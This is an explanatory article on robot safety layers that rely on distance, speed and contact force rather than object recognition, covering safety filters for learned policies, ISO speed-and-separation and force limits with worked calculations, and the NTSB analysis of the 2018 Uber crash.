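# Robot safety layers that work from distance, speed and force without recognizing objects

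## What is a safety layer that does not need to recognize objects?

A robot safety layer is the part of a robot's control system that checks the robot's motion and slows, changes or stops it when it breaks a safety condition. Many safety layers first have to recognize an object in the camera image, for example as a person, a dog or a cardboard box, and then apply the rule for that type of object. Others use only physical quantities, such as the distance to the nearest surface, the speed at which the gap closes or the force of a contact. They react the same way to a child, a chair and an object that has never appeared in any dataset. These layers are called class-agnostic because they don't need a class, which is a label for the type of object.

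Factories have long used such layers around robots that repeat a fixed programme. The layers are now also useful for robots that learn their movements from data, because nobody can list in advance everything such a robot will meet.

### A kitchen arm, its policy and its filter

Someone asks a robot arm beside a kitchen sink to put a mug in the sink. A glass carafe and a pan of hot oil stand on the counter, a charging cable hangs over the edge, and a cat is walking towards the arm. The arm's software can recognize mugs, sinks, plates and people, but not the carafe, pan, cable or cat.

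The controller that turns the request into motion is a learned policy, a model trained on recorded examples to map camera images and an instruction to movements. A policy that takes an ordinary sentence as its instruction and handles images, language and movement in one model is usually called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA typically produces action chunks, which are short sequences of movements, and the robot carries out each chunk before the next one arrives.

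In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) trained an existing VLA on 430 demonstrations in which a person steered a robot arm by remote control to put a banana into a bowl. None of the demonstrations contained an obstacle. The policy's inputs were camera images, the instruction sentence and the robot's joint positions, none of which represented free space. On a cluttered table, the arm picked up the banana but struck several other objects on the way. Likewise, nothing in the kitchen arm's policy keeps it away from a carafe unless its training happened to cover carafes.

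One remedy sits between the policy and the motors. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines a safety filter as a supervisory scheme that monitors a system continuously and adjusts its planned actions when a catastrophic failure would otherwise follow. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides the filter into a monitor, which evaluates each proposed command, and an intervention mechanism, which replaces the unsafe ones. A common form of intervention changes as little as possible. If the policy proposes a command u₀, the filter sends the motors the command u that

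minimizes ‖u − u₀‖² among all commands that meet the safety condition.

If u₀ meets the safety condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the robot the nearest command that does. The filter can run much faster than the policy (150 times a second in the banana experiment), so it can respond to a cat that arrives in the middle of a chunk. Whether it needs to recognize the cat depends on how the engineers wrote the safety condition.

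### What happens to things outside the list

A condition that refers to types of object needs a list of types, and any such list is finite. The list of object and person types available to a robot's perception or safety rules is called a closed-world vocabulary. In practice the list usually belongs to an object detector, a program that draws boxes in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. The detector discards every box that scores below a threshold. It is also trained to treat anything off the list as background (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025, *FindMeIfYouCan*).

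The software can therefore mistake an unlisted object for a listed one, labeling the pan of hot oil a "bowl" and applying its rules for bowls. It can also miss the object entirely and plan as though the cable were part of the counter.

Neither failure is rare. Montoya and colleagues examined a standard test that gives detectors photographs chosen to contain unfamiliar objects. A detector trained on driving scenes found nothing above its threshold in 59 percent of the images in one set and 45 percent in another. For a detector trained on 20 everyday categories, the figures were 27 and 36 percent. These are percentages of images, not objects, and general photographs are a hard case for a driving detector, so the figures do not apply directly to a kitchen. On the cleaned-up test that the same researchers built, unknown objects that resembled known ones were easier to locate but were more often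 mislabeled as known ones, while objects unlike anything in training were harder to locate. The same pattern probably holds in a kitchen, where a detector might label a carafe as a bottle and miss a cable.

A longer list of known objects helps only up to a point. The robot-safety method in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) looks objects up in a table of 338 categories, which has entries as specific as "phone charger" and "pan lid" but is still finite. Open-vocabulary detectors accept arbitrary words, but Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026) note in *Identifying the Unknown* that many of them, including the widely used YOLO-World and OWLv2, need someone to supply the candidate names while the robot is running. Another detector, YOLOE, can work without that prompt by matching what it finds against a built-in vocabulary of 4,585 tags, many of which do not name objects.

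Allgeuer and colleagues took a different approach for a robot that works at a table. They trained a model on images of the empty table so that it learned to reconstruct the scene without objects. The system draws a box wherever the live image differs from the reconstruction, and a second model then tries to name the contents. The first step doesn't need to know what the objects are. It does need a workspace the robot already knows, such as a laboratory table, so it may not work in a busy kitchen.

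### A crash that turned on labels

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted the car from a Volvo sport utility vehicle. Its software detected her in good time but failed to brake, largely because of how it used its classification of her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes software that sorted things on the road into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other".

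The software used an object's label to predict where it would go. An object in a traffic lane labelled "vehicle" was generally given the goal of travelling along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history, its earlier measured positions, to compute likely paths. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and started again. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

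Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, with the car at 44 mph, and the software labelled her a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds the lidar, a laser scanner on the roof, detected her, and the software changed the label to "other" and predicted that she would stay still. At 4.2 seconds it labelled her a vehicle again, and at 3.9 seconds it predicted that she would move along the lane next to the car's. For about the next second the label alternated between vehicle and "other", and each change reset the prediction to standing still. At 2.6 seconds the software labelled her a stationary bicycle, and a tenth of a second later a bicycle moving along the neighbouring lane. At 1.5 seconds it labelled her "other" again, now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it labelled her a bicycle with a predicted path fully in front of the car, and there was no longer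 room to steer around her. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber's software delayed braking further with a one-second pause before any emergency response, which the company had added out of concern that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake hard unnecessarily. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the collision, and the design did not permit hard braking just to reduce the force of a collision. The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, which may not have begun before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

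The car had room to stop. It was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and build up that braking at 5 metres per second cubed, which gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres from 45 mph. An object's speed and direction can be calculated from its successive positions without knowing what it is. The sensors supplied those positions for more than five seconds, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified the object.

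Labels were not the only factor in the death. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's weak safety culture among the contributing factors. The woman who was killed entered the car's lane only about 1.5 seconds before the impact, so a label-free rule that checked only the space straight ahead would have reacted almost as late as Uber's software did and would not have saved her. A useful rule also has to use the motion of things beside the lane. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, but the simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the system relied on recognizing pedestrians.

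By the time Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and no longer had the one-second pause. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through the newer software and reported that it would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. The newer software also labelled the woman correctly, so the rerun doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions would have helped without the correct label.

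### Four kinds of protection without labels

A class-agnostic safety layer acts on sensor data without first identifying the object detected. Four kinds matter most for robot arms and similar machines. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it, and the class-agnostic form treats anything that comes near as a possible person. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below the threshold of pain or injury. Contact sensing detects that the robot has touched something and triggers a reaction. A barrier function is a number, computed from depth data, that stays positive while the robot is clear of every measured surface, and a safety filter limits how fast that number may fall.

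| Kind | What it measures | When it acts | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and separation monitoring | Distance to whatever is approaching, and how fast the gap closes | Before contact | The sensors detect the approaching body, and the robot's stopping time is known |
| Power and force limiting | Force and pressure of a contact, or the robot speed that would produce them | At contact | The limit suits the body part and the shape of the tool |
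| Contact sensing | Unexpected load on the joints, or pressure on the robot's surface | After contact begins | The touch is strong enough to register, and the reaction is fast enough |
| Barrier function from depth data | Which parts of the space around the robot contain a surface | Before contact | The sensors capture every obstacle, and the robot follows the corrected command closely |

The methods in the table apply to the cat one after another. Speed and separation monitoring or a barrier function can keep the arm away while the cat is still at a distance. If the cat jumps into the arm's path, force limits restrict how hard the arm hits it, and contact sensing can make the arm stop or back off.

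All four still depend on measurement. Wilkinson and colleagues, whose filter belongs in the last row, say their guarantee is geometric and holds only if perception supplies a conservative bound on the obstacles' shape, one that errs on the large side. The layer therefore requires less of perception than a detector does, because it has to establish that something occupies a place but not what that thing is.

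In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue against purely geometric filters. They call traditional barrier functions "semantic-agnostic" and object that these treat all things alike as obstacles, whatever the task. For example, a kitchen arm may have to pick up a mug without touching a carafe, but a filter that detects only surfaces has no basis for treating the two differently. If it keeps the gripper away from both, the arm can't do its task. Hu and colleagues therefore use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to name the single most critical obstacle, preferably from a predefined list. Their method therefore depends on naming objects, which a purely geometric filter does not need to do.

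### Where the industrial rules come from

Speed and separation monitoring and power and force limiting are established industrial methods with published requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers industrial robots in ISO 10218, whose previous edition dates from 2011. In 2016 it added ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, which work near people and often without a fence. In February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, ISO published a revised ISO 10218 that incorporates this specification, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

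The content of ISO/TS 15066 is now in Part 2 of the standard, which covers complete robot installations. *The new standards for industrial robots*, a guide from the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, lists three types of collaboration there: the two methods just named and hand-guided control, in which a person leads the robot by hand. For power and force limiting, the standard distinguishes quasi-static contact, where the robot clamps a body part that cannot get away, from transient contact, where it pushes a body part that can move away. It sets limits on pressure, which matter most for sharp edges, and on force, which matter for broad surfaces such as the arm.

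The standard also specifies how reliable each safety function must be. A protective stop, for example, must reach performance level d by default, on a scale from a to e, unless the designer justifies another level through a more extensive risk assessment. This requirement covers the whole chain from sensor to brake, so a research filter does not meet it just by working well in a laboratory. Barrier functions come from control theory and are not among the three types of collaboration.

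On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed both parts of the new edition in its Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows them can now presume conformity with the Machinery Directive requirements they cover. Both parts concern industrial robots, so an arm in a private kitchen is outside their scope.

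## How does a robot keep its distance from something it cannot name?

Many times a second, speed and separation monitoring (SSM) compares the measured gap between the robot and whatever is nearest to it with the protective separation distance, which is the gap the robot needs to stop before contact. When the measured gap is smaller, the robot has to slow down or stop. ISO/TS 15066 (*Robots and robotic devices*, 2016) defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permitted distance between a dangerous moving part of the robot and a person in the shared workspace. The definition mentions only people, but the calculation works for anything that has a position and a speed.

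### The six terms

The protective separation distance is a sum of six lengths:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person covers before the robot has stopped. It equals the person's speed v_h multiplied by the sum of the robot's reaction time T_r and its stopping time T_s. If the system does not measure the person's speed, v_h is 1.6 metres per second, a walking pace. S_r is the distance the robot travels towards the person while reacting, and S_s is the distance it travels while braking.

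The remaining terms allow for the limits of measurement. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensed area before the sensor registers it. For a light curtain, a row of parallel beams that responds when something interrupts one of them, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives C as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain can detect. A curtain that can detect a 30 mm object therefore adds 128 mm to the required distance. Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position, and Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position, typically about a tenth of a millimetre for an arm.

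Multiplying speed by time is a simplification. Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues (2021), in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, write S_h, S_r and S_s as integrals of speed over time. The integrals reduce to products if the robot keeps a constant speed while it reacts and then brakes evenly, and if the person's speed changes slowly compared with the robot's. Pupa and colleagues consider the last condition true of ordinary work beside a robot, but it may not be true of an animal that can start running within a fraction of a second.

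### What a tenth of a second of delay costs

In *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues apply the formula to the UR10e, a collaborative arm from the Danish company Universal Robots. They use a robot speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm, and leave out C and Z_d because these depend on the sensor. The table repeats their calculation and adds a version in which a camera and its software need another 100 ms to deliver a measurement.

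| Term | Calculation | Reaction 4 ms | Reaction 104 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel, S_h | 1.6 m/s × (reaction + 0.1 s) | 0.166 m | 0.326 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting, S_r | 5 m/s × reaction | 0.020 m | 0.520 m |
| Stopping distance, S_s | Given | 0.050 m | 0.050 m |
| Robot position uncertainty, Z_r | Given | 0.00005 m | 0.00005 m |
| Sum | | 0.236 m | 0.896 m |

The 4 ms are two cycles of the arm's controller and include no time for sensing. Because the person and the robot both keep moving during a delay, each extra millisecond adds 6.6 mm and the 100 ms add 0.66 m, almost three quarters of the new total. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, which describes a laser-scanner monitoring method, therefore includes a separate term for sensor delay, multiplied by the combined speed of robot and intruder.

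The published example also underestimates braking distance. An arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to rest in 100 ms travels 250 mm, not 50 mm. With that correction, the two sums become 0.44 m and 1.10 m. Real arms may also need longer than 100 ms. For its UR5 and UR10 arms, the generation before the UR10e, Universal Robots (2017) put the realistic maximum time for one type of emergency stop at about 400 ms. For another type, it gave an absolute worst case of 1,250 ms, which would require all joint monitoring to fail at once. Even at 1 m/s, an arm that takes 400 ms to stop needs about 0.85 m, before any allowance for the sensor.

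The stopping time T_s and stopping distance S_s are harder to fix in advance when a learned policy controls the robot, because nobody knows which movement it will command. On Universal Robots' arms, the installer can set limits for both. According to the company's manual page *Configurable Safety Functions*, the arm then reduces its speed so that it can always stop within those limits. T_s and S_s therefore have known upper bounds whatever the policy commands.

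Walking robots have no such bound yet. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* calculates the distance for a humanoid behind a light curtain and finds that its stopping time depends on the balancing policy and the phase of its step. The calculation therefore uses the worst stopping time measured, and the resulting distance is not certified. The humanoid can also walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side, so their speeds add up. To limit this, the engineers restricted where and how fast the robot could walk.

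Even well-measured values drift as a machine ages. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, payload, floor surface, wear and dirty sensors among the causes. In its example, a robot moving at 1 m/s with a reaction time of 0.2 s, braking of 2 m/s² and 0.33 m of allowances needs 1.90 m of separation. Under worse operating conditions, a robot measured at 2.0 m from a person was about 0.86 m too close.

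### From a distance to a speed limit

The formula can also run in the other direction and turn a measured gap into the highest speed at which the robot may approach. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, write the stopping distance as v²/2a, where a is the robot's braking deceleration, and put all allowances into C. The equation is then quadratic in the robot's speed, and its solution for a measured gap S is

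v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − a·T_r − v_h

With the values from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* and a person who walks at 1.6 m/s, the limit rises with distance as follows.

| Measured gap | Highest speed towards the person |
|---|---|
| 0.65 m | 0 |
| 1.0 m | 0.32 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.72 m/s |
| 1.9 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 3.0 m | 1.66 m/s |

The robot has to be stationary when the person is 0.65 m away, because the person walks 0.32 m during the reaction time and the allowances account for the other 0.33 m.

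The required distance depends heavily on the speed an engineer assumes for the person. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets it at 0.8 m/s, citing the size of the working space. The arm in that experiment moved at no more than 0.3 m/s, so the required distance is about 0.35 m if the arm brakes evenly. The default of 1.6 m/s would give about 0.53 m. Faroni and colleagues set the person's speed to zero when they estimate how long a planned path will take, because a planner can hardly predict how people will move. In the table's example, this assumption would raise the arm's speed limit at a distance of 1 m from 0.32 to about 1.3 m/s. That may be acceptable for choosing between paths, but it would be unsafe for limiting the speed of the moving arm.

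### Fixed zones and continuous limits

In most factory systems, an engineer calculates the distances once, for the worst case, and draws zones around the robot, so the system does not calculate this limit while the robot runs. The robot runs at full speed while the outer zone is clear, slows when something enters it, and stops when something enters the inner zone.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a variant with a horizontal laser scanner, in which the robot's speed rises linearly from zero at the edge of the inner zone to normal at the edge of the outer one. One reason for the straight line was that the safety assessor can follow it during acceptance tests. If its endpoints meet the formula, the line never exceeds the exact limit, because that limit, shown in the table above, is a curve that bulges upwards. For example,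 a line from zero at 0.65 m to 1.0 m/s at 1.9 m allows 0.28 m/s at 1 m, slightly less than the exact 0.32 m/s.

Zones waste space and time because they must be large enough for the robot's fastest movement, even when the robot is moving slowly or away from the person. A continuous system recalculates the limit during the motion. Pupa and colleagues count only the part of each link's speed that points towards the person. Their software multiplies the planned speed by a factor between 0 and 1 and leaves the path unchanged, so a solution always exists, even if it is a complete stop.

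*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that combines learned control with conventional factory automation. It surrounds each link of the robot arm with a sphere that grows as the link speeds up. Production took 11 percent longer than with no safety intervention. The system recalculates the spheres every 0.1 s, so a person who steps forward just after one calculation may go unnoticed for almost as long as the camera delay in the example above. A continuous limit also requires good measurements of speed and direction, whereas a zone only has to detect that something has entered it.

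### What the sensors return

Standards do not prescribe how the robot detects an approach. Joe Falco, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told Tech Briefs that they leave this mainly to the integrator, the company that installs the robot.

A light curtain detects only whether something has interrupted a beam. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction across a flat plane, but many installations use it only to detect whether an object has entered a zone. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the main weakness of industrial zone systems, which register only that an object of some minimum size has entered a zone. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) reports that laser scanners in NIST's test installation instead measured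 the position and velocity of "humans (or any moving objects)", and the system used these measurements to compute the safe distance.

Other sensors are mounted on the robot itself, where the arm cannot block their view of what is close to it. In *Speed and Separation Monitoring using on-robot Time-of-Flight laser-ranging sensor arrays*, Kumar, Arora and Sahin (2019) fitted three rings of eight sensors to a UR10 arm. A time-of-flight sensor sends out light and calculates distance from the time the reflection takes to return. Each sensor on the arm measured distances up to 1.5 m within a 25-degree cone, 30 to 50 times a second. They estimated the closing speed from how much the shortest measured distance changed from one reading to the next, without identifying what was approaching.

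The sensors also detected the arm's own links and the fixed objects around it, so the software simulated the reading each sensor should give and ignored readings that matched. This step needs a geometric model of the arm and the workspace, but not the names of the objects. In a kitchen, nobody has modelled the counter and the mug in advance, and the arm has to touch the mug to do its task.

Capacitive skin covers the arm with electrodes that create an electric field, and an approaching body changes the field. The skin detects this change without identifying the body, but the reading depends on the body's size, shape, material and electrical grounding as well as its distance. Escaida Navarro and colleagues report that people register reliably because they are large and conduct electricity reasonably well, while small or non-conductive objects are harder to detect. They see this as a possible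 advantage for detecting people, because water or dirt on the skin then causes little disturbance. A cat would probably give a weaker signal than an adult, and the glass carafe weaker still. Escaida Navarro and colleagues put the range of proximity sensing below roughly 50 cm, which is enough only if the sensor and the brakes are both fast.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance to whatever reflects them. It can also measure how fast the reflecting surface is approaching from the shift in the waves' frequency, so the formula can use that speed without waiting to compare successive positions.

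### Systems that look for a person first

Some systems that follow the same formula do recognize what they are keeping away from. Švarný and colleagues combined a camera that records colour and depth with OpenPose, a program that finds human joints and facial features in images. The robot slowed down when any monitored body part came near and stopped only for the head, which allowed closer cooperation than a single distance for everything would. In an earlier experiment, Švarný, Straka and Hoffmann added 15 cm to the stopping distance for the head and 10 cm when they treated the robot's hand as if it held a sharp tool (*Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction*, 2018).

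Such a system responds only to what OpenPose recognizes as part of a person, so a cat, or a worker the program misses, has no effect on the robot's speed. Svarny and colleagues discarded every detection with a confidence below 0.6, a threshold they chose from the program's false alarms on a scene without people. They also ignored the legs, assuming the operator would behave normally. They state that the system does not meet the reliability requirements for safety equipment.

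A class-agnostic system stops the robot even when it cannot tell what it has measured, but a pose-based system that misses a person lets the robot continue at full speed. ISO/TS 15066 requires a protective stop when the control system detects a failure in its safety-related parts, but a missed person does not count as a detected failure, because the software is working normally and reports an empty workspace.

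There is still a strong incentive to add recognition, because it can let the robot work faster. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people so that the robot can speed up when they are far enough away. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* proposes telling people from machines, so that a passing transport vehicle slows the arm less than a person would. Under that rule, a person mistaken for a machine loses some protection.

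### A certified arm from 2026

Range-based detection is also used in a certified robot arm, according to its maker. In the February 2026 press release *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849*, Mantis Robotics describes the MR-1 as the first high-speed industrial arm without a fence to receive this certification. SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS, issued the certificate. Mantis says that the arm measures range to detect "dynamic objects" and adjusts its speed to them, that all its safety functions reach performance level d, and that it moves at up to 10 m/s. The system seems to work without identifying the type of object, but the description doesn't specify whether a person standing still counts as a dynamic object.

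Mantis gives no stopping time or detection range in the announcement. With the arm moving at 10 m/s and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, a delay of 100 ms would add 1.16 m to the required separation, more than the arm's 0.9 m reach. The arm can presumably use its top speed only when nobody is close. The certificate refers to Part 1 of ISO 10218, which covers the robot, so whoever installs the arm still has to assess the complete installation under Part 2.

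### The cat and the walking adult

The formula does not need an object label, but engineers fill it with values that describe a walking adult. The default of 1.6 m/s is the walking speed in ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* also gives 2 m/s for a reaching arm. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and older. These assumptions do not cover a running child, or the cat walking towards the kitchen arm if the cat starts to run.

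With the values from the speed table, an arm moving at 1 m/s has a separation of 1.90 m. If the cat runs at 5 m/s, the formula requires 4.28 m, which is more than many kitchens have. If the arm starts to react when the cat is 1.90 m away and the two are moving straight towards each other, they meet after about 0.32 s. By then the arm has braked for only 0.12 s and is still moving at about 0.76 m/s.

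The cat's size and posture matter as well. Falco's installation at NIST had laser scanners at workers' ankle level, where the legs of anyone standing or walking cross the scanning plane. These scanners would miss a cat on the kitchen counter. Sensors on the arm suit a counter better, but they can leave gaps. Eight 25-degree cones, spaced evenly around one of Kumar and colleagues' rings, leave 20-degree gaps that are each about 35 cm wide at 1 m. An adult's torso would usually extend into a neighbouring cone, but a cat facing the arm could fit between two of them.

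The arm's designer could use the cat's speed instead of the person's. With 5 m/s in the formula, the arm may move at only about 0.2 m/s when the cat is 1.9 m away, and must stay still whenever the cat is within 1.33 m. An arm that shares a counter with a cat would hardly ever move. To get more work out of it, the designer has to accept some contact and limit how hard it is.

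## How hard may a robot touch someone when it does not know which body part it will hit?

Under power and force limiting (PFL), the contact limits depend on the body part, the shape of whatever hits it, and whether the person can move away. A robot that cannot measure these things has to move slowly enough to stay within the limits for the worst combination of them.

### Brief, lasting and trapped contact

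Transient contact can turn into quasi-static contact. When an arm pins a hand to the counter, the first half second counts as transient and the pressing that follows as quasi-static. Engineers also call a contact constrained if the body part is trapped, for example between the robot and a table, and unconstrained if the body part can move away.

ISO/TS 15066 limits force and pressure for each region of the body. The limits for brief contact are at least twice as high as those for lasting contact, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adopted the limits unchanged, but in an "informative" annex, so they are guidance. Its annex on the protective separation distance is "normative", or binding, according to the contents list of the British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025).

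A contact has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that even when padding spreads the force and keeps the pressure low, a hard push can still overload deeper tissue or knock a person over.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

The force of an impact peaks within a few hundredths of a second. Most robots cannot react that fast, so the robot must already be moving slowly enough when it makes contact. To find the right speed, ISO/TS 15066 models the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents soft tissue, and its stiffness k is the force needed per unit of compression. Each mass is an effective mass, the mass that the robot or the body part appears to have at the point and in the direction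 of contact.

The robot arrives at speed v, and the body part is at rest. The spring compresses until both move at the same speed. Because the total momentum stays the same, that speed is v × m_robot / (m_robot + m_human). The two masses now have less kinetic energy between them than the robot had before the impact. The difference is ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass:

μ = 1 / (1/m_human + 1/m_robot)

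The model puts all of the missing energy into the spring. A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal, with the highest permitted force F_max, gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The reduced mass is always smaller than either mass, so a light body part that is free to move absorbs little energy, even from a heavy robot.

### A hand and a chest

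The KUKA iiwa, a collaborative arm, weighs about 24 kg. Under a simple rule in ISO/TS 15066, its effective mass with no payload is half that, or 12 kg.

A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. Its force limit is 140 N for lasting contact and 280 N for a brief impact. If the hand is free to move, the reduced mass μ of the hand and arm is 0.57 kg, and the arm may move at up to 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000) = 1.35 m/s.

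A chest has an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and the same two force limits. Here μ is 9.2 kg, so the arm may move at up to 280 / √(9.2 × 25,000) = 0.58 m/s.

The standard also lists a permitted energy for each region, which can be compared with the energy calculated from the force limit. For the chest, the calculation gives 280² / (2 × 25,000) = 1.57 J, and the standard lists 1.6 J. For the hand, it gives 0.52 J, slightly more than the standard's 0.49 J.

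A hand pinned to the counter cannot move back, so it acts like an infinitely heavy object. The reduced mass is then the robot's full 12 kg, and the speed limit falls from 1.35 m/s for a free hand to 0.30 m/s. The table applies the same calculation to other body regions, using the values listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023).

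| Body region | Force limit, lasting contact | Stiffness | Effective mass | Highest speed of a 12 kg arm, brief contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Pelvis | 180 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.75 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.72 m/s |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.61 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.33 m/s |
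| Hand, pinned | 140 N | 75 N/mm | Cannot move | 0.30 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | No impact allowed |

The hand can be at either end of the range of safe speeds, depending on whether it is trapped, so knowing the body part is not enough. Svarny and colleagues treated the chest as the worst case for their KUKA arm. They assumed a contact area of 1 cm² and a pressure limit of 240 N/cm², which gave 0.50 m/s, and ran the arm at 0.42 m/s near people. At 0.42 m/s, the model predicts about 400 N on a pinned hand, above the 280 N limit. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives lower speeds for the back of the hand, 0.32 m/s for a KUKA iiwa and 0.26 m/s for the UR10e. Those figures match the formula if the hand cannot move and the effective mass is about 10 kg for the iiwa and 15 kg for the UR10e.

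### Who the limits come from

Many of the limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a measuring device against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began. Other values come from earlier recommendations by German accident insurers. According to Zanella and colleagues, both sources examined only slow, sustained contact. The factor of two for impacts was added in the standard, which cites evidence that tissue tolerates short loads better. Slides by Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, separate values verified in volunteer studies from those taken from the literature without such a check.

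A contact at the limit may hurt, but it probably does not injure a healthy adult if the surface is blunt. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* describes the third quartile of the volunteers' results as the usual basis for a limit, which means three quarters of the volunteers start to feel pain at or below that value. In this study's own tests, the third quartile for the onset of pain was lower than the limits in ISO/TS 15066, and the third quartile for the most pain people could bear was higher. Very few of the volunteers who reached their maximum had even minor bruises.

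There is less direct evidence on impacts. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* notes that most earlier studies tested only pinching or clamping. Its own trial tested impacts, but only on two places on the body and with two contact surfaces, because time and money were limited. Accident insurers have since compiled impact limits for 24 places on the body, according to DGUV's *guideline for conversion table cobots*.

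The Mainz study did not include children or people in poor health. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* reports later tests on 90 volunteers, all men, at 15 places on the body. These gaps matter less in a factory, where the people near the robot are working adults. ISO 10218 does not cover a kitchen arm, and there are no pain limits for small children or cats near one. ISO said in 2016 that it expected the values to change, and in June 2025 it marked the specification for revision.

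### How heavy an arm appears to be

A simple rule estimates an arm's effective mass as its payload plus half the mass of its moving parts, but Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues showed in 2021 that this rule is incorrect. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) cite this finding and agree that engineers should use the reflected mass, which is the effective mass calculated from the arm's posture and the direction of contact. For example, an outstretched arm is harder to push back along its length than sideways.

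*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) finds that the simple rule overestimates the mass in most cases, which makes robots needlessly slow, but could let them move too fast in the rest. The paper also describes the collision model as overcautious because it assumes a fully inelastic collision, while real impacts usually fall between inelastic and elastic.

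The error matters less when the robot hits a light body part that is free to move. The Schunk arm in Thumm and colleagues' experiments had a reflected mass of 4.26 kg at the point of contact. Using this value instead of 12 kg in the example above raises the speed limit for a pinned hand from 0.30 to 0.50 m/s. The limit for a free hand rises only from 1.35 to 1.41 m/s, because the hand is much lighter than either robot arm.

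The payload also adds to the effective mass, and DGUV warns that heavy workpieces normally cause contacts to exceed the limits. A kitchen arm should therefore have a lower speed limit when it lifts a full pan. A safety layer without object recognition cannot look up the pan's weight, so it has to measure the load or assume the heaviest one the arm can carry.

### Sharp edges and the 0.25 m/s rule

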